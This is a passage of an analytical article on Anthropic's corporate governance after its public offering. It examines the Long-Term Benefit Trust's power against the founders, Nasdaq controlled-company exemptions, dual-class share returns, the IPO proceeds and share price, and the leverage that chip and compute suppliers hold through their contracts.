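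According to Popular AI, the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company and choose directors, but they have never been able to order it to withhold a model. The founders therefore keep the initiative, because executives choose what to propose to the board and how to describe the risks.

In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, published on the first day of trading, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked who could refuse when commercial interests and the mission conflict. The clearest test would be dismissing the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Four trust directors could vote to do this without asking stockholders. He would keep his board seat, because the founders' company elects its occupant. The founders could then ask the employees to help them overrule the trust, if the override covers such a decision, or threaten to leave with the employees, as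 OpenAI's staff threatened to do.

Class F alone would not defeat the trust in that dispute. It did not take away any seat the trust had controlled, and it gives the founders no vote on who runs the company from day to day. The argument that the founders have subordinated the trust therefore depends mostly on the override and the approval requirement for the trust's fourth seat. If the founders control both, the trust keeps its majority only as long as they allow it. If the override needs a large majority of employees and someone independent approves the fourth director, the trust can still oppose the founders on most questions.

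### A controlled company with an executive on the nominating committee

Nasdaq, where Anthropic trades, treats a company as controlled when one person or group holds more than half of the votes for electing its directors. A controlled company may do without some of the exchange's usual safeguards, including a majority of independent directors and a fully independent nominating committee, but it still needs an independent audit committee.

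The trustees are independent of management, and KSL reports that their power over the board gives Anthropic this status. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chair of its board, on its nominating and governance committee, which would ordinarily exclude her because she is a manager.

That committee also has a small part in choosing trustees. The existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote but must notify the committee in advance, according to Zinner. The notice requirement doesn't let the committee veto an appointment, but it gives Daniela Amodei a chance to object before the appointment is final, and trustees who want a good relationship with the company might listen. Trustees serve one-year terms and may serve any number of them.

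Other board committees and roles partly offset this. Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the trust appears to have elected, make up the board's safety and risk committee, and Hastings is the lead independent director. The trust's directors can therefore examine safety questions without a founder on the committee, but they still depend on Anthropic's staff for information.

### Investors bought the shares anyway

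Large investors have opposed unequal votes for years but still buy shares in companies that have them. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that 41% of companies floated in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. His figures, which Lichtenberg cites, also show that technology companies with several classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This does not show that unequal votes improve performance, since investors are keen to buy into the most promising companies, whose founders can therefore probably demand more votes.

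Anthropic's public offering raised about $81 billion before the underwriters bought extra shares. Seven companies bought another $26 billion of Class N stock in a private sale, and the underwriters' extra shares brought the total to nearly $120 billion. Some buyers may have disliked the terms and bought anyway, so the amount raised is not evidence that they preferred those terms.

The early share price is no better a measure of their opinion, because it rose and fell while the charter's division of power stayed the same. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the shares rose 17% on their first day from an offer price of $83. The next day they traded close to $83 again before recovering to $88.91. Within a week they fell below the offer price, as Terrats reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), but by 4 December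 they stood about 45% above it, according to another Fortune article.

A price for the non-voting Class N shares would be more informative, but they do not trade on the exchange. Exor's purchase at The Economist gave a rough value for six board seats because Exor bought two classes of shares at different prices. Even if Class N shares did trade, the gap between their price and that of Class A shares would probably be small, because Class A votes cannot normally change a result while the founders agree.

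Scholars have concentrated on whether the structure can resist commercial pressure. *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 10 November 2026) is an interview with Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School about what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Tallarita studies unequal voting rights and companies' promises to people other than shareholders. In 2020 he and Lucian Bebchuk argued that corporate leaders have little incentive to protect other groups at shareholders' expense, so general promises to do so achieve little.

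That argument is a reason to value trustees who own no stock, because they lose nothing if safety reduces Anthropic's profits. It is also a reason not to rely on the founders alone, however sincere they are, while they own shares worth billions of dollars. But the directors the trust appoints decide what the company does, and the trustees can only replace them. So the trust's independence depends on how Anthropic pays those directors as well as on how it pays the trustees.

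### Pressure from suppliers

Anthropic's partners can influence it without votes. All seven buyers in the private sale (Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC) make chips or sell computing capacity, and five already supplied Anthropic directly or through others. Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their Class N shares do not, such as conditions on when Anthropic can draw financing and remedies if it fails to pay rent.

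Anthropic had roughly $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing capacity and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that fell due in the year after 30 September. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If the board delayed a model for safety reasons, Anthropic might miss such a target and lose money it had planned to use for its other obligations.

The flotation eased this pressure somewhat. Google bought $10 billion of new shares, and the conditional financing Anthropic could still request from it fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. AMD bought $2.5 billion of shares, which likewise replaced money that would have depended on the delivery and deployment of its chips. Anthropic now has that cash whatever happens to its own revenue or AMD's chips. There is no public evidence that a supplier has used its contracts to influence a safety decision,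 but the trust cannot protect Anthropic from the contracts' terms just by electing different directors.
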